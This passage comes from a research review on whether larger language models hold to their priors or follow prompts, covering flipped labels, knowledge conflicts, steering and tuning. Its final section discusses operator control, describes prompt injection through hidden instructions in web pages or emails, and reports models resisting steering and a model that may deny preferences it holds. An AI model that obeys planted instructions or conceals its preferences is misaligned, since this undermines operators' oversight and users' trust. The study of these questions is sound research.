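Gao and Gao then removed the heads in the upper part of each model one at a time. The table gives the number of heads with a clear effect and, in brackets, the sum of their separate effects in nats. Removing a reader lowers the margin. Removing a head in the last row raises P, so in the intact model that head suppresses the words' usual meaning.

| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
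|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 (−2.08) | 48 (−2.60) | 89 (−4.69) | 103 (−5.94) |
| Heads that hold down word meaning | 23 (+1.73) | 24 (+2.06) | 54 (+3.61) | 74 (+4.03) |

The smallest model already has readers, brakes and the repeat signal. Gao and Gao conclude that following flipped labels requires only a change in the balance between existing components, not a new one. The "emergent" ability in the 2023 experiment therefore looks gradual, since R and P both grow steadily before the margin crosses zero.

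They also single out the quantity in the last row of the table as the one that rises with the flipped-label margin, and suggest that larger models suppress their priors more. This is harder to accept, because the readers' summed effect also rises with each increase in size, and four models can't show which of the two matters more.

A rough calculation also counts against it. P is the contribution of word meaning that remains after these heads have acted. If the heads' separate effects added up, word meaning would contribute 2.8 nats without them in the smallest model (1.10 + 1.73) and 6.9 in the largest (2.85 + 4.03). The heads would cancel 57% to 61% of that contribution at every model size. Their effect would then grow roughly in proportion to the prior, so the larger models' advantage would have to come from the readers. This is only suggestive, because the effects of single heads don't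 add up exactly.

Most of the pull itself comes from elsewhere. In the models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, removing the MLPs outside the last layers took away 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with symbols, so those MLPs seem to supply much of the label words' meaning.

Gao and Gao wrote down their predictions before running the tests, and several failed:

- They expected the summed effect of the brakes on the ordinary margin to rise at every size. It rose from 0.8 to 3.8 nats up to 4 billion parameters, then fell to 3.3.
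- They expected a negative flipped-label margin at 1.7 billion parameters. It was +0.14, although the uncertainty includes zero.
- They expected the smallest model to have a margin below 0.3 nats with rare words as labels. It was 0.62.
- They expected that adding the repeat signal artificially would help at every size. At 4 billion parameters the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

None of these failures changes the pattern in R and P, but they suggest that the account is more reliable for identifying the parts than for predicting their strength in a model nobody has measured.

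The evidence on size also comes from only one model family, up to 8 billion parameters, tested on short sentences with two classes and twelve examples. On a task with four news topics, Kossen and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and flipped labels widened with size. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B have values of R and P close to those of Qwen3-4B, but each was measured at only one size, so they can't show a trend. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning also raises both values about 2.5-fold.

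Whether a model develops readers depends on more than its parameter count. Gao and Gao tested saved versions of two OLMo-2 models from different points in training. The 7-billion-parameter model had begun to retrieve labels by class by the time it had seen 630 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter model never did in 4 trillion tokens, although the smaller Qwen3-0.6B has readers. The test prompts differed between the two model families, so this comparison is rough.

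### Where stored facts and context compete

A false statement about a capital conflicts with a stored fact rather than a word's meaning, and may involve different heads. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Yu and colleagues found some heads that raised the logit of the memorised capital and others that raised the logit of the capital named in the prompt. By strengthening or weakening a single head while the model ran, they could make the model answer with the prompt's capital up to 88% of the time.

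*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) disputes that heads divide neatly into memory heads and context heads. In its tests, the most influential heads often supported both the memorized answer and the answer in the prompt at once. Turning down a supposed memory head may therefore also weaken the model's use of its prompt.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a mechanism more general than an attention head. They trained Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 models to answer from the prompt or from memory, as instructed. In each model they found a single direction (a fixed pattern of change to the activations in one layer) that switched the model between the two sources. The direction also worked in versions of the models without this training.

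Two explanations were given earlier for why larger models resist false statements. They may have stronger priors, or they may be more likely to treat such statements as mistakes. If the second is right, larger models might have a different usual value along this direction, so comparing that value across several sizes of one model family could help tell the explanations apart.

### Examples as evidence

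A Bayesian account of in-context learning treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about which rule the text follows. By Bayes's rule,

log-odds after the examples = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the examples are under one rule than under the other. Suppose a model starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against the labels being reversed, which is 6.9 nats, and each example is twice as probable if they are. Each example then adds 0.69 nats, and an ideal reasoner would be undecided after ten. (These figures are invented.)

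Real models gain less from each further example, so the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to flipped labels replaces N, the number of examples, with N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, the model above would need 100 examples instead of ten.

They extend the formula to activation steering, in which researchers add a multiple m of a chosen direction to the activations:

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α).

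Here b is the prior log-odds, negative for an unlikely rule, and a is how far one unit of steering shifts them. Steering therefore acts as a change to the prior and can substitute for examples. In the invented case, a steering vector that adds 3.45 nats to the log-odds halves the gap that the examples have to close, and the number of examples needed falls from 100 to 25.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers in the character of, for instance, a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then had it answer yes or no to statements such a character might make. They fitted a, b, γ and α on some steering strengths and used the formula to predict the model's behaviour at others. The predicted and observed behaviour had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before the character's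 answers became more likely than its own, with a correlation of 0.97.

The formula works only within limits. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. It also describes averages over many prompts, not single answers.

The Bayesian account doesn't predict an effect of model size, because it doesn't specify how b and γ change as models grow, but it does identify them as the quantities to measure. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B as well as it fitted the smaller models. Llama-3.1-70B needed fewer examples, which could reflect either a weaker prior or more effective examples, and Bigelow and colleagues don't separate the two. Gao and Gao's results suggest more effective examples, at least for labels.

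A good fit is also only weak evidence that models do Bayesian inference. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a similar formula to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.163, and three non-Bayesian formulas had errors of 0.160 to 0.168. Arora and colleagues say this doesn't prove the models are Bayesian. In their toy models, though, the Bayesian formula best predicted a whole learning curve from its first 5%.

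Arora and colleagues trained the same toy models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. The fitted prior eventually shifted abruptly to that source, and the shift took more fine-tuning in larger networks. This is evidence that a larger network's prior can be harder to change by retraining, but not that it is harder to change by prompting. The largest network had only 114 million parameters. All the networks were also given the same amount of compute, so the smaller ones had seen the original text more times and the networks differed in more than size.

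In these formulas, the effect of the examples grows without limit, which conflicts with the levelling off that Kossen and colleagues observed. Gao and Gao found signs of a limit in the readers' attention. One strong reader gave 18% of its attention to the matching labels when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine, so the extra examples mostly divided up the same share. A formula fitted on prompts with twelve examples overestimated the attention that more than 90% of heads gave to matching labels in prompts with eighteen.

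A ceiling on attention is only indirect evidence of a ceiling on the push, because more examples might still make the copied signal cleaner.

### More features, more noise

Shi and colleagues do derive a prediction about size. In their simplified task, each example has several input numbers and a label that is their weighted sum, and a one-layer network has to infer the weights from the examples. As before, r, the number of features the network can use, stands in for model size. They prove that the best network of a given size uses the r features that vary most and ignores the rest. A larger network therefore uses all the features a smaller one does, plus some that vary less.

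If the network trained on long prompts, its expected squared error on a new prompt with M examples is approximately

U + [(r + 1)S + rU + rσ²] / M,

where S is the strength of the signal in the features it uses, U is the strength of the signal in those it ignores, and σ² is the variance of the errors in the labels. A larger r reduces U, because the network misses less. It also increases the terms in brackets, because every additional feature lets in more chance variation from the examples.

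Suppose four features contain the whole signal, S and σ² are both 1, and the prompt has 16 examples. A network with four features has an error of (5 + 4)/16, or 0.56. With eight features the error is (9 + 8)/16, or 1.06, which is worse than ignoring the examples and always answering zero. With 160 examples both errors shrink to a tenth of these values. The theory therefore predicts that noise in the examples harms larger models' accuracy more, mainly when the prompt has few examples, and that larger models can still do better overall if the weaker features contain useful signal.

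Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer network, where size means the number of attention heads and the best small network is part of the best large one. They also added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and examined attention in two real models. In the last layer, Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only two models, and attention in one layer doesn't measure how much the sentence changed the answer.

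The theory agrees with some of the behaviour of larger models. They lose more accuracy than smaller models when a minority of labels are wrong, and in Kukreja and colleagues' tests, including a random word in the prompt shifted that word's logit more in larger models.

The theory fails when every label is reversed. In the one-layer network, the prediction is proportional to the sum of each label multiplied by its input, so changing the sign of every label changes the sign of the prediction, whatever the value of r. A small network would therefore follow the reversed rule exactly as well as a large one, but small language models mostly fail to follow it. As noted earlier, the theory lacks a prior in favour of the ordinary labels.

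### Activation steering in larger models

If larger models were harder to steer in general, activation steering should also weaken with size. In the Bayesian formula, *a* would shrink relative to *b*. Different direct tests have found that activation steering weakens with size, strengthens with size, or shows no clear trend.

The decline comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusing harmful requests, trying each layer in turn. For the largest change in the probability of the matching answer, they fitted the curve

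y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Almost all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and there is hardly any over the much larger step to 70 billion. A curve with three adjustable numbers can also fit three declining points almost regardless of what causes the decline. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional layers of a larger model drown out the added vector, but they tested only one behaviour.

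Comparisons of this kind lack a common unit, because the same vector may be a large disturbance in one model and a small one in another, depending on the size of the activations. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steering Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The unscaled vectors were 12% to 27% as large as the activations, with no regular relation to model size.

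With unscaled vectors and a fixed layer, steering's effect on the first word of the answer seemed to grow steadily with model size. When Wu and colleagues scaled the vectors to the activations but still chose the layer and strength by hand, the share of concepts they could steer was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest, which could be mistaken for a collapse. They then chose the layer and strength separately for each model on one set of concepts and tested them on another. Steering worked at every size, and the trend was no longer significant.

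The best estimate is that the target concept's log-probability lead rises by 0.31 with each doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The models span about four and a half doublings, so the interval is consistent with a total change across that range of between about −0.5 and +3.3. This is decent evidence against a steep decline in this family, but it doesn't show that steering is equally effective at every size. Steering also worked in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but these came from several families and the search for the best layer was coarser, so their results can't be used to extend the trend.

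Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the number of steerable concepts in Pythia models rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The average increase in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. Neither the number of steerable concepts nor Billa's measure for predicting them grew after 2.8 billion parameters.

That measure applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and checks whether the right word already ranks first. Steering tends to work where the right word ranks first, and this happens for more concepts in larger models. Billa doesn't describe scaling the steering vectors to each model's activations, so part of the increase could come from differences in activation size between models.

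Some large models can also recover after steering has changed their output. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a question about probability by describing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again on probability. The model openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%.

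The comparison controls for steering strength better than most, because the researchers adjusted the steering until first attempts were about equally poor. But only one model shows the effect clearly, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of its size from that of its design or training. Much of the self-correction also seems to be a reaction to the text already written. Even without steering, the same model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases when the researchers started its answer with off-topic text.

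This kind of resistance differs from holding on to a prior. The added direction was unrelated to the user's question, so a model that returned to the question was following its prompt. When told to get back on track after going off-topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of its answers, up from 7.4%, and the instruction had a greater effect in larger models.

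## Separating model size from training data and tuning

Developers who make a model larger usually also change the training text, train for longer and revise the tuning. Researchers who study priors mostly work with finished models, so a trend from small models to large ones could come from size or from any of these other changes. How well an experiment isolates size depends on which models it compares.

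### What stays constant within a family

| Family | Training text | What changes along with parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 300 billion tokens at every size | Compute |
| PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) | 780 billion tokens at every size | Compute |
| Qwen3 | A reported 36 trillion tokens at every size | Compute, and possibly tuning |
| Cerebras-GPT | More text for larger models | Compute and text |
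| Ministral-3 | A reported 1 to 3 trillion tokens | Compute, and possibly text and tuning |
| Commercial families | Mostly secret | Possibly everything |

Pythia is the best suited to this comparison because its training text is public and the same at every size. But this means that its smaller models saw far more text relative to their size, about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the model with 160 million parameters and 25 for the one with 12 billion, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio of 20. The smallest models had probably learned nearly all they could hold, while the largest would have gained more from further text. A trend within Pythia therefore shows what happens when parameters increase but text doesn't, whereas developers normally train larger models on more text too.

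Cerebras-GPT is closer to the practice of increasing training text in proportion to parameters. Under that practice, a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much text and takes a hundred times the compute, so comparing its models can't separate the effect of size from that of text. Kukreja and colleagues' finding that false claims shift larger models less is more convincing because it appears in both families. The shift shrank somewhat more steeply with size in Cerebras-GPT, which may be due to the extra text or to some other difference between the families.

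Few studies compare models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. Google trained one version of PaLM-62B on 780 billion tokens and another on 1.3 trillion. *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested instruction-tuned versions of both on 11 classification tasks. The table shows results where arbitrary symbols replace the ordinary labels and a model has to learn what each symbol stands for from examples. Guessing would score 42.4%.

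| Model | Training text | Accuracy with task instructions (%) | Accuracy without instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 billion | 780 billion tokens | 57.0 | 50.5 |
| 62 billion | 1.3 trillion tokens | 56.3 | 51.0 |
| 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | 70.7 | 58.1 |

Adding parameters helped a good deal, while adding text hardly helped. But the extra parameters raised compute 8.7-fold, and the extra text raised it only 1.7-fold. Each average also covers at most 1,100 test items, so a real gain of two or three points from the extra text could have gone undetected. This is weak evidence that the influence of examples depends more on parameters than on text. Text may matter more for the strength of the prior. On Memo Trap, McKenzie and colleagues saw larger models get worse as training continued, with their parameter counts fixed.

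### Pooling families

Many papers pool models from several families and compute one correlation with size. Fouilhé and colleagues also report the correlation within each group of models, which shows how far it can differ from the pooled one. The table gives rank correlations between parameter count and the memorised-answer rate.

| Models | Capitals | Company headquarters | Official languages |
|---|---|---|---|
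| Pythia (7 models) | +0.82 | −0.56 | +0.68 |
| GPT-2 (4) | +1.00 | Undefined | −0.20 |
| Qwen3, base (5) | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.70 |
| Qwen3, post-trained (6) | +0.14 | +0.94 | +0.60 |
| Ministral-3, base (3) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct (3) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning (3) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| All 31 pooled | +0.48 | +0.77 | +0.43 |

For capitals, the pooled figure is lower than the figure for every group except post-trained Qwen3, so pooling hides much of the trend. For official languages it does the reverse. The pooled correlation is positive and statistically significant, although the correlation is negative in four of the seven groups. (Groups of three or four models are too small to establish a trend of their own.)

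Pooling results across model families is misleading because families differ in how often they give memorised answers, even at similar sizes. Among base models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, Pythia gave the memorised capital 44% of the time, Ministral-3 67% and Qwen3 28%. The amount of training text doesn't explain this order, since Qwen3 had the most and gave the fewest memorised answers. Some other difference between the families must matter, perhaps the kind of text or how often it included passages followed by questions.

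Model size in the pool also correlates with release date. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has no model above 1.5 billion parameters, while Ministral-3 dates from December 2025 and starts at 3 billion. Anything developers changed in between will look like an effect of size. The significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they treat the 31 models as independent even though the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 appears three times, as a base model and in two tuned versions.

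### Base and tuned versions of the same model

A base model and its tuned version have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, so comparing them isolates the effect of tuning.

Tuning made PaLM worse at overriding its prior when labels were reversed. PaLM followed the reversed labels often enough that its accuracy, scored against the correct labels, fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below chance. But tuning also helped the models learn "foo" and "bar" as labels. On that task, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and nearly matched PaLM-62B. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened both the models' ability to learn new labels and their reliance on what labels mean, but strengthened the reliance more. The tuning data is a likely cause, because its labels were ordinary words used correctly, which rewards a model for relying on their meanings.

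Tuning doesn't always have this effect. In the same experiments, text-davinci-002 followed reversed labels most closely, and it was tuned to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues left the OpenAI models out of their analysis of tuning because they couldn't tell whether InstructGPT and GPT-3 shared a base model.

Gao and Gao separately measured how tuning affects the push from the examples and the pull of word meaning in Qwen3-4B. The push rose from 2.87 to 7.30 nats and the pull from 2.52 to 6.75 nats, so the ratio of pull to push hardly changed (0.88 to 0.92). They had predicted that only the pull would rise.

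Multiplying every margin by the same number makes a model more confident without changing any of its answers, and tuning had roughly this effect. The margin with reversed labels rose from 0.35 to 0.55 nats, which is still small and in favour of the examples. Gao and Gao also report that tuning strengthened the heads that suppress word meaning, because removing a group of them raised its pull by 4.9 nats in the tuned model and about 2 in the base model. But that effect grew by the same factor of about 2.5, so it may be part of the general rise in confidence.

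*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison for false statements. The study gave three pairs of models between 764 and 870 false claims each, first as a bare sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") and then as a short passage, such as one about Messi's career in the NBA. The table shows how often each model followed the claim, before and after tuning.

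| Model | Bare sentence, base → tuned (%) | Passage, base → tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100.0 → 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

Tuning made all three models much harder to steer with a sentence but barely harder to steer with a passage. Greater knowledge can't explain the drop of 41 to 50 points with a sentence, as it might between a small model and a large one, because tuning adds little knowledge compared with pretraining. A small part of the drop comes from answers that matched neither side, which rose from none to 48 of the 870 prompts in Gemma.

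Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuning raised the memorised-answer rate in some models and lowered it in others. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the rate fell by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and 5.0 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning, but rose by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. The two Ministral versions come from the same base models, so the difference between them must come from Mistral's tuning. For facts about book authors, tuning the 8-billion-parameter models lowered the rate by 59.8 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 61.6 points in Ministral-3 Instruct.

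Tuning can also flatten a size trend. In the Ministral-3 base models, the rate for capitals rises from 30% at 3 billion parameters to 67% at 14 billion. Tuning added 56.5 points to the smallest model and 22.3 to the largest, so the Instruct versions have rates of roughly 87% to 89%. Their rank correlation with size is still +1.00 because it depends only on the order of the models, not the size of the differences between them.

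In Du, Wastl and colleagues' experiment, most tuned models accepted false statements less often than their base versions. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with false statements 18.1% more. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that tuning made Qwen3 rely more on the prompt, so this seems to come from how Alibaba tuned that family. In several models, tuning had the largest effect on responses to phrasings that vary how certain the speaker sounds, so these models may partly have learned to discount claims made with "might".

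Some tuned families decline more steeply on Resisting Correction, perhaps because helpful assistants correct mistakes. This is consistent with most of these results.

These comparisons show that tuning can change behaviour as much as a large change in size, though they don't support a general rule that tuning makes models hold to their priors. The Qwen3 base models' rate for capitals rose by 14 points between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and tuning the 14-billion-parameter model lowered it by 26. Much of the evidence on hints and sycophancy comes from tuned models, where a size trend could easily result from differences in how developers tuned each size.

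Tuning seems to adjust existing parts of the network. Pandere and colleagues ranked attention heads by their influence on the choice between the stored fact and the false claim. Base and tuned versions shared most of their top heads, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt reduced context-following by 31 to 83 points in the base models, and by less in the tuned ones, which already followed the context less. Gao and Gao also found that the heads they identified in the Qwen3-4B base model still accounted for most of the effect after tuning. All these models have 3 or 4 billion parameters, so neither study shows whether tuning works the same way in much larger ones.

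### Why the effect of tuning can reverse

Studies may disagree partly because developers stop tuning at different points. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek et al., 2024) followed three models of about 7 billion parameters through instruction tuning and measured how often they gave the prompt's answer when it conflicted with a stored fact. For Llama 2 7B tuned on TULU, the rate rose from 30% to 60% early on and then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared in Mistral and Pythia models, with two other sets of tuning data, and on Memo Trap, where accuracy rose from 40% to 70% and then declined.

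Context-following doubled early in tuning, then fell back almost to the base model's level, so comparing only the base and final models would have shown almost no effect. Some of the early rise may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since an answer counts as context-following only if the prompt's claim appears in the output.

To find the cause of the fall, Goyal and colleagues changed the tuning data for Llama 2 7B:

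- Removing every example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5% of the data, didn't stop the fall on questions about capitals. New facts about capitals were therefore not the cause.
- Keeping only the examples that came with a context, about 30% of the data, didn't stop it either.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context almost eliminated it.

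The harmful examples were those whose context repeated information the model had already learned, such as a summary of Messi's career followed by a question about his nationality. Goyal and colleagues explain the timing with a proof about a one-layer transformer. Early in tuning, the model does badly on examples it can answer only from the context, so these dominate the updates and shift its attention toward the context. Once it handles them well, the remaining error comes mostly from the redundant examples. The model can reduce that error by relying on stored information, so its attention shifts away from the context again.

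This account implies that the effect of tuning depends on model size, which Goyal and colleagues didn't test. A larger model has stored more facts before tuning starts, so more of the tuning examples will be redundant for it. The same data could then make a large model rely more on its memory than a small one. That would help explain why Longpre and colleagues found that larger T5 models were less likely to follow altered passages after ordinary training on question answering.

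The mix of tuning examples matters in other work too. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models became worse at using information from prompts in the chat format. The three tuning datasets they examined contained few instructions that depended on text supplied by the user. Marking those instructions with a special token during tuning taught the models to use such text more when the token was present. The chat-format result is a reason for caution about Fouilhé and colleagues' figures, which come from tuned models tested without that format.

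### Training models to rely on the prompt

Wei, Hou and colleagues designed symbol tuning to make models learn from examples. They trained Flan-PaLM models further on 22 classification datasets, replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of characters so that the models could no longer guess the task from the labels' meanings. The training data contained no reversed labels.

Even so, symbol tuning raised the models' accuracy against the reversed labels by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion. This brought them back to about the level of the original PaLM models or slightly above it, undoing the loss from instruction tuning. On some datasets the models now clearly followed the reversed labels, but on average they were still not significantly better than chance.

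Despite its gain, the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points of accuracy with ordinary labels, while the larger models improved by 1 to 4. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. If so, larger models are better able to learn to follow the prompt without losing their priors.

Li and colleagues further trained T5 and PaLM models to answer questions, trying to teach them both to use relevant passages and to ignore irrelevant ones. If a passage contained an answer to the question, the model had to give that answer, whether it was true or false. If the passage was irrelevant or there was none, the model had to give the answer it would have given before this training.

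After this training, PaLM-540B followed altered passages 24 times as often as it did after ordinary training on question answering. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the ordinary version followed them at most about 4% of the time. The model also ignored irrelevant passages 1.6 times as often as the original PaLM-540B, so it hadn't just learned to copy from any passage. The training didn't teach it the false answers either, since it gave them 0.7% of the time without a passage, compared with 0.6% before. The largest model's strong resistance was evidently not a fixed result of its size, at least for questions of this type.

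The benefits of such training may not carry over to other kinds of conflict. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the Alpaca tuning data, increasing its size by a tenth. Llama 2 7B then followed altered biographies more often but did no better on Memo Trap. Its accuracy on ordinary reading comprehension fell from 76% to 62%, perhaps because it had learned to avoid answers that matched its own knowledge. Li and colleagues report no such loss on ordinary passages, possibly because their data also included many true passages.

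Models that learn to rely on the prompt can become worse at using their stored knowledge. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, and either none, four or all eight were about the question's field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better on new questions that came with helpful documents, but worse when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents. The pattern held across model sizes. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues also found that models tuned with context depend more on the supplied text and less on what they have stored.

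This kind of training seems to raise the push and lower the pull. A model that becomes easier to steer may therefore have lost some of its ability to answer on its own, and a test that uses only false statements won't reveal the loss.

Uzunoglu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. To reach a given accuracy on a task, a model must store some minimum amount of information about the task in its weights. That minimum never rises when the model can read more context, because the model can ignore the extra tokens. A model with more context may therefore need less stored knowledge, but this doesn't guarantee that training will make it store less. In very small networks trained on artificial tasks, training had this effect for some tasks (such as string operations) but not for others (such as single-digit arithmetic).

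The length of text that a model reads at once in pretraining can have a similar effect. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 20 to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of books, changing only this length. At every size, accuracy on questions without supporting text peaked at a length of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. The models were small, and the runs with longer text used more compute. But newer model families generally train on longer text than older ones, so two models with the same parameter count and number of training tokens may differ in how much knowledge they have stored.

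## What the trend would mean for control and oversight

Companies that build products on a language model, usually called operators, seldom retrain it. They write a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message, and edit it when the model does something they don't want. If the trend towards stronger priors weakened such instructions, operators would lose their main means of correction. The argument for concern has four steps:

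1. Operators correct models largely through prompts.
2. As models grow, their priors gain on the context.
3. Corrections in the prompt therefore lose force.
4. A mistaken or harmful default then becomes hard to fix without retraining.

### How well the steps hold up

The first step is broadly true of operators, but prompts were never a very secure control. Guardrails are the instructions in a system prompt that define how a model should behave. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) notes that models often break them even when nothing later in the conversation conflicts with them. Developers can also train the same behavior into the weights, and operators can limit what a model has access to. A model that ignores an instruction not to send emails still can't send one if the operator hasn't connected it to an email account.

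The second step holds only for some kinds of conflict. In most families tested, larger models accept false statements less often, but they follow reversed labels better. Results on the strong-prior tasks were mixed.

The third step doesn't follow from the second if "gain" only means that priors get stronger, because the push from an instruction can grow too. But a model can pass a research test of steerability and still be far too unreliable for an operator. Wei and colleagues counted a bare majority as an override, whereas an operator might want the unwanted answer at most once in 1,000 runs. With two possible answers, that takes a margin of ln 999, or 6.9 nats. If the default has a pull of 3 nats, the instruction needs a push of 9.9 nats. In the largest model that Gao and Gao tested, reversed labels won by 1.05 nats on average, and at that margin the ordinary label would still come up about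 a quarter of the time.

A better prompt often helps, although the fourth step assumes it won't. One worked example removed the decline on Redefine, and a coherent passage overcame priors that a bare sentence could not. A more serious difficulty is that an operator has to notice a bad default before correcting it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred from thousands of forced choices that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. They add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

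### Do larger models follow instructions against their defaults?

In the most direct test, larger models were easier to steer away from their priors. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters ordinary tasks, such as classifying sentiment, and told them to answer in a non-standard way, for instance by choosing an incorrect option. The smallest models almost always gave the standard answer anyway, and models followed the instruction more often as size increased.

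The small models failed in this way even on items they clearly knew how to solve. Checking those items matters because a model that gets most sums wrong would seem to obey an instruction to give wrong answers. On one set of arithmetic problems, accuracy under normal instructions rose from 8.7% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest.

For short, explicit instructions, this is good evidence against the third step, at least in models with up to 27 billion parameters. It also agrees with most of Samsami and colleagues' results for such instructions.

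An operator's instruction also has to last for a whole conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) assigned characters to models and followed them through long dialogues. As the dialogues went on, features of the assigned character became rarer and the model's usual manner returned. Larger models drifted less, and this effect held in a regression that controlled for model family and character. But even the largest models drifted by a statistically significant amount, and they lost the character faster in goal-directed dialogues.

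Written-out reasoning doesn't reliably help models follow a system prompt. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Turning reasoning on raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores in nearly every category but often lowered the Claude models' scores, especially in cases of conflict. The paper attributes the difference to training as well as size.

A larger model's responsiveness to good corrections may not help much when an overseer suspects a factual mistake but can't supply the right answer. The model's confidence is also a poor warning sign. In Seo and colleagues' tests, larger models tended to become more confident after changing their answers, even when the original answer was correct.

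### The danger of following any context

An operator could easily correct a model that always followed its context, but anyone else could misdirect it just as easily. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* points out that attackers can exploit a strong tendency to follow instructions to take control of an application.

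A model should weigh each part of its context by its source and purpose. If the system prompt says to answer only in Spanish, the model should do so, but if the same sentence appears in a web page the user wants summarised, the model should treat it as material to summarise. Some trained limits should also hold against an operator's instructions, for instance when a system prompt asks for help with a crime.

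A model can get closer to this ideal while its average rate of context-following falls. In an invented example, a small model follows 70% of its operator's instructions and 60% of instructions planted by attackers, while a large model follows 90% and 20%. If the two kinds of instruction are equally common, the average falls from 65% to 55%. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the large model was harder to control, although it obeys its operator more often and attackers much less often.

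*IHEval* (2025) measures part of this ability by testing whether models follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a system message overrides conflicting lower-ranking instructions. Within each family, the larger model generally did better, both when instructions agreed and when they conflicted. But in most families other than GPT and Qwen-2, the performance gap between the two conditions widened with size. When instructions conflicted, Claude Haiku beat the larger Claude Sonnet on 5 of the 9 tasks.

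The gap can widen even if larger models obey the hierarchy more often. If scores rose from 60% to 90% without a conflict and from 30% to 45% with one (these figures are also invented), the gap would grow from 30 to 45 points. The Claude result is more worrying because the larger model did worse on tasks with conflicting instructions. *IHEval* interprets the pattern as a lack of training in resolving conflicts. Both competing instructions are in the prompt, so a failure may have little to do with the model's prior.

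### Facts, habits and goals

Most of the size trends found so far concern facts, while the fear of losing control is mainly about behaviour. Resistance in one area seems to be a poor guide to resistance in the other. Larger models often resist false claims more but follow odd instructions better, which we should expect if they have learned to treat false claims as mistakes and odd instructions as requests.

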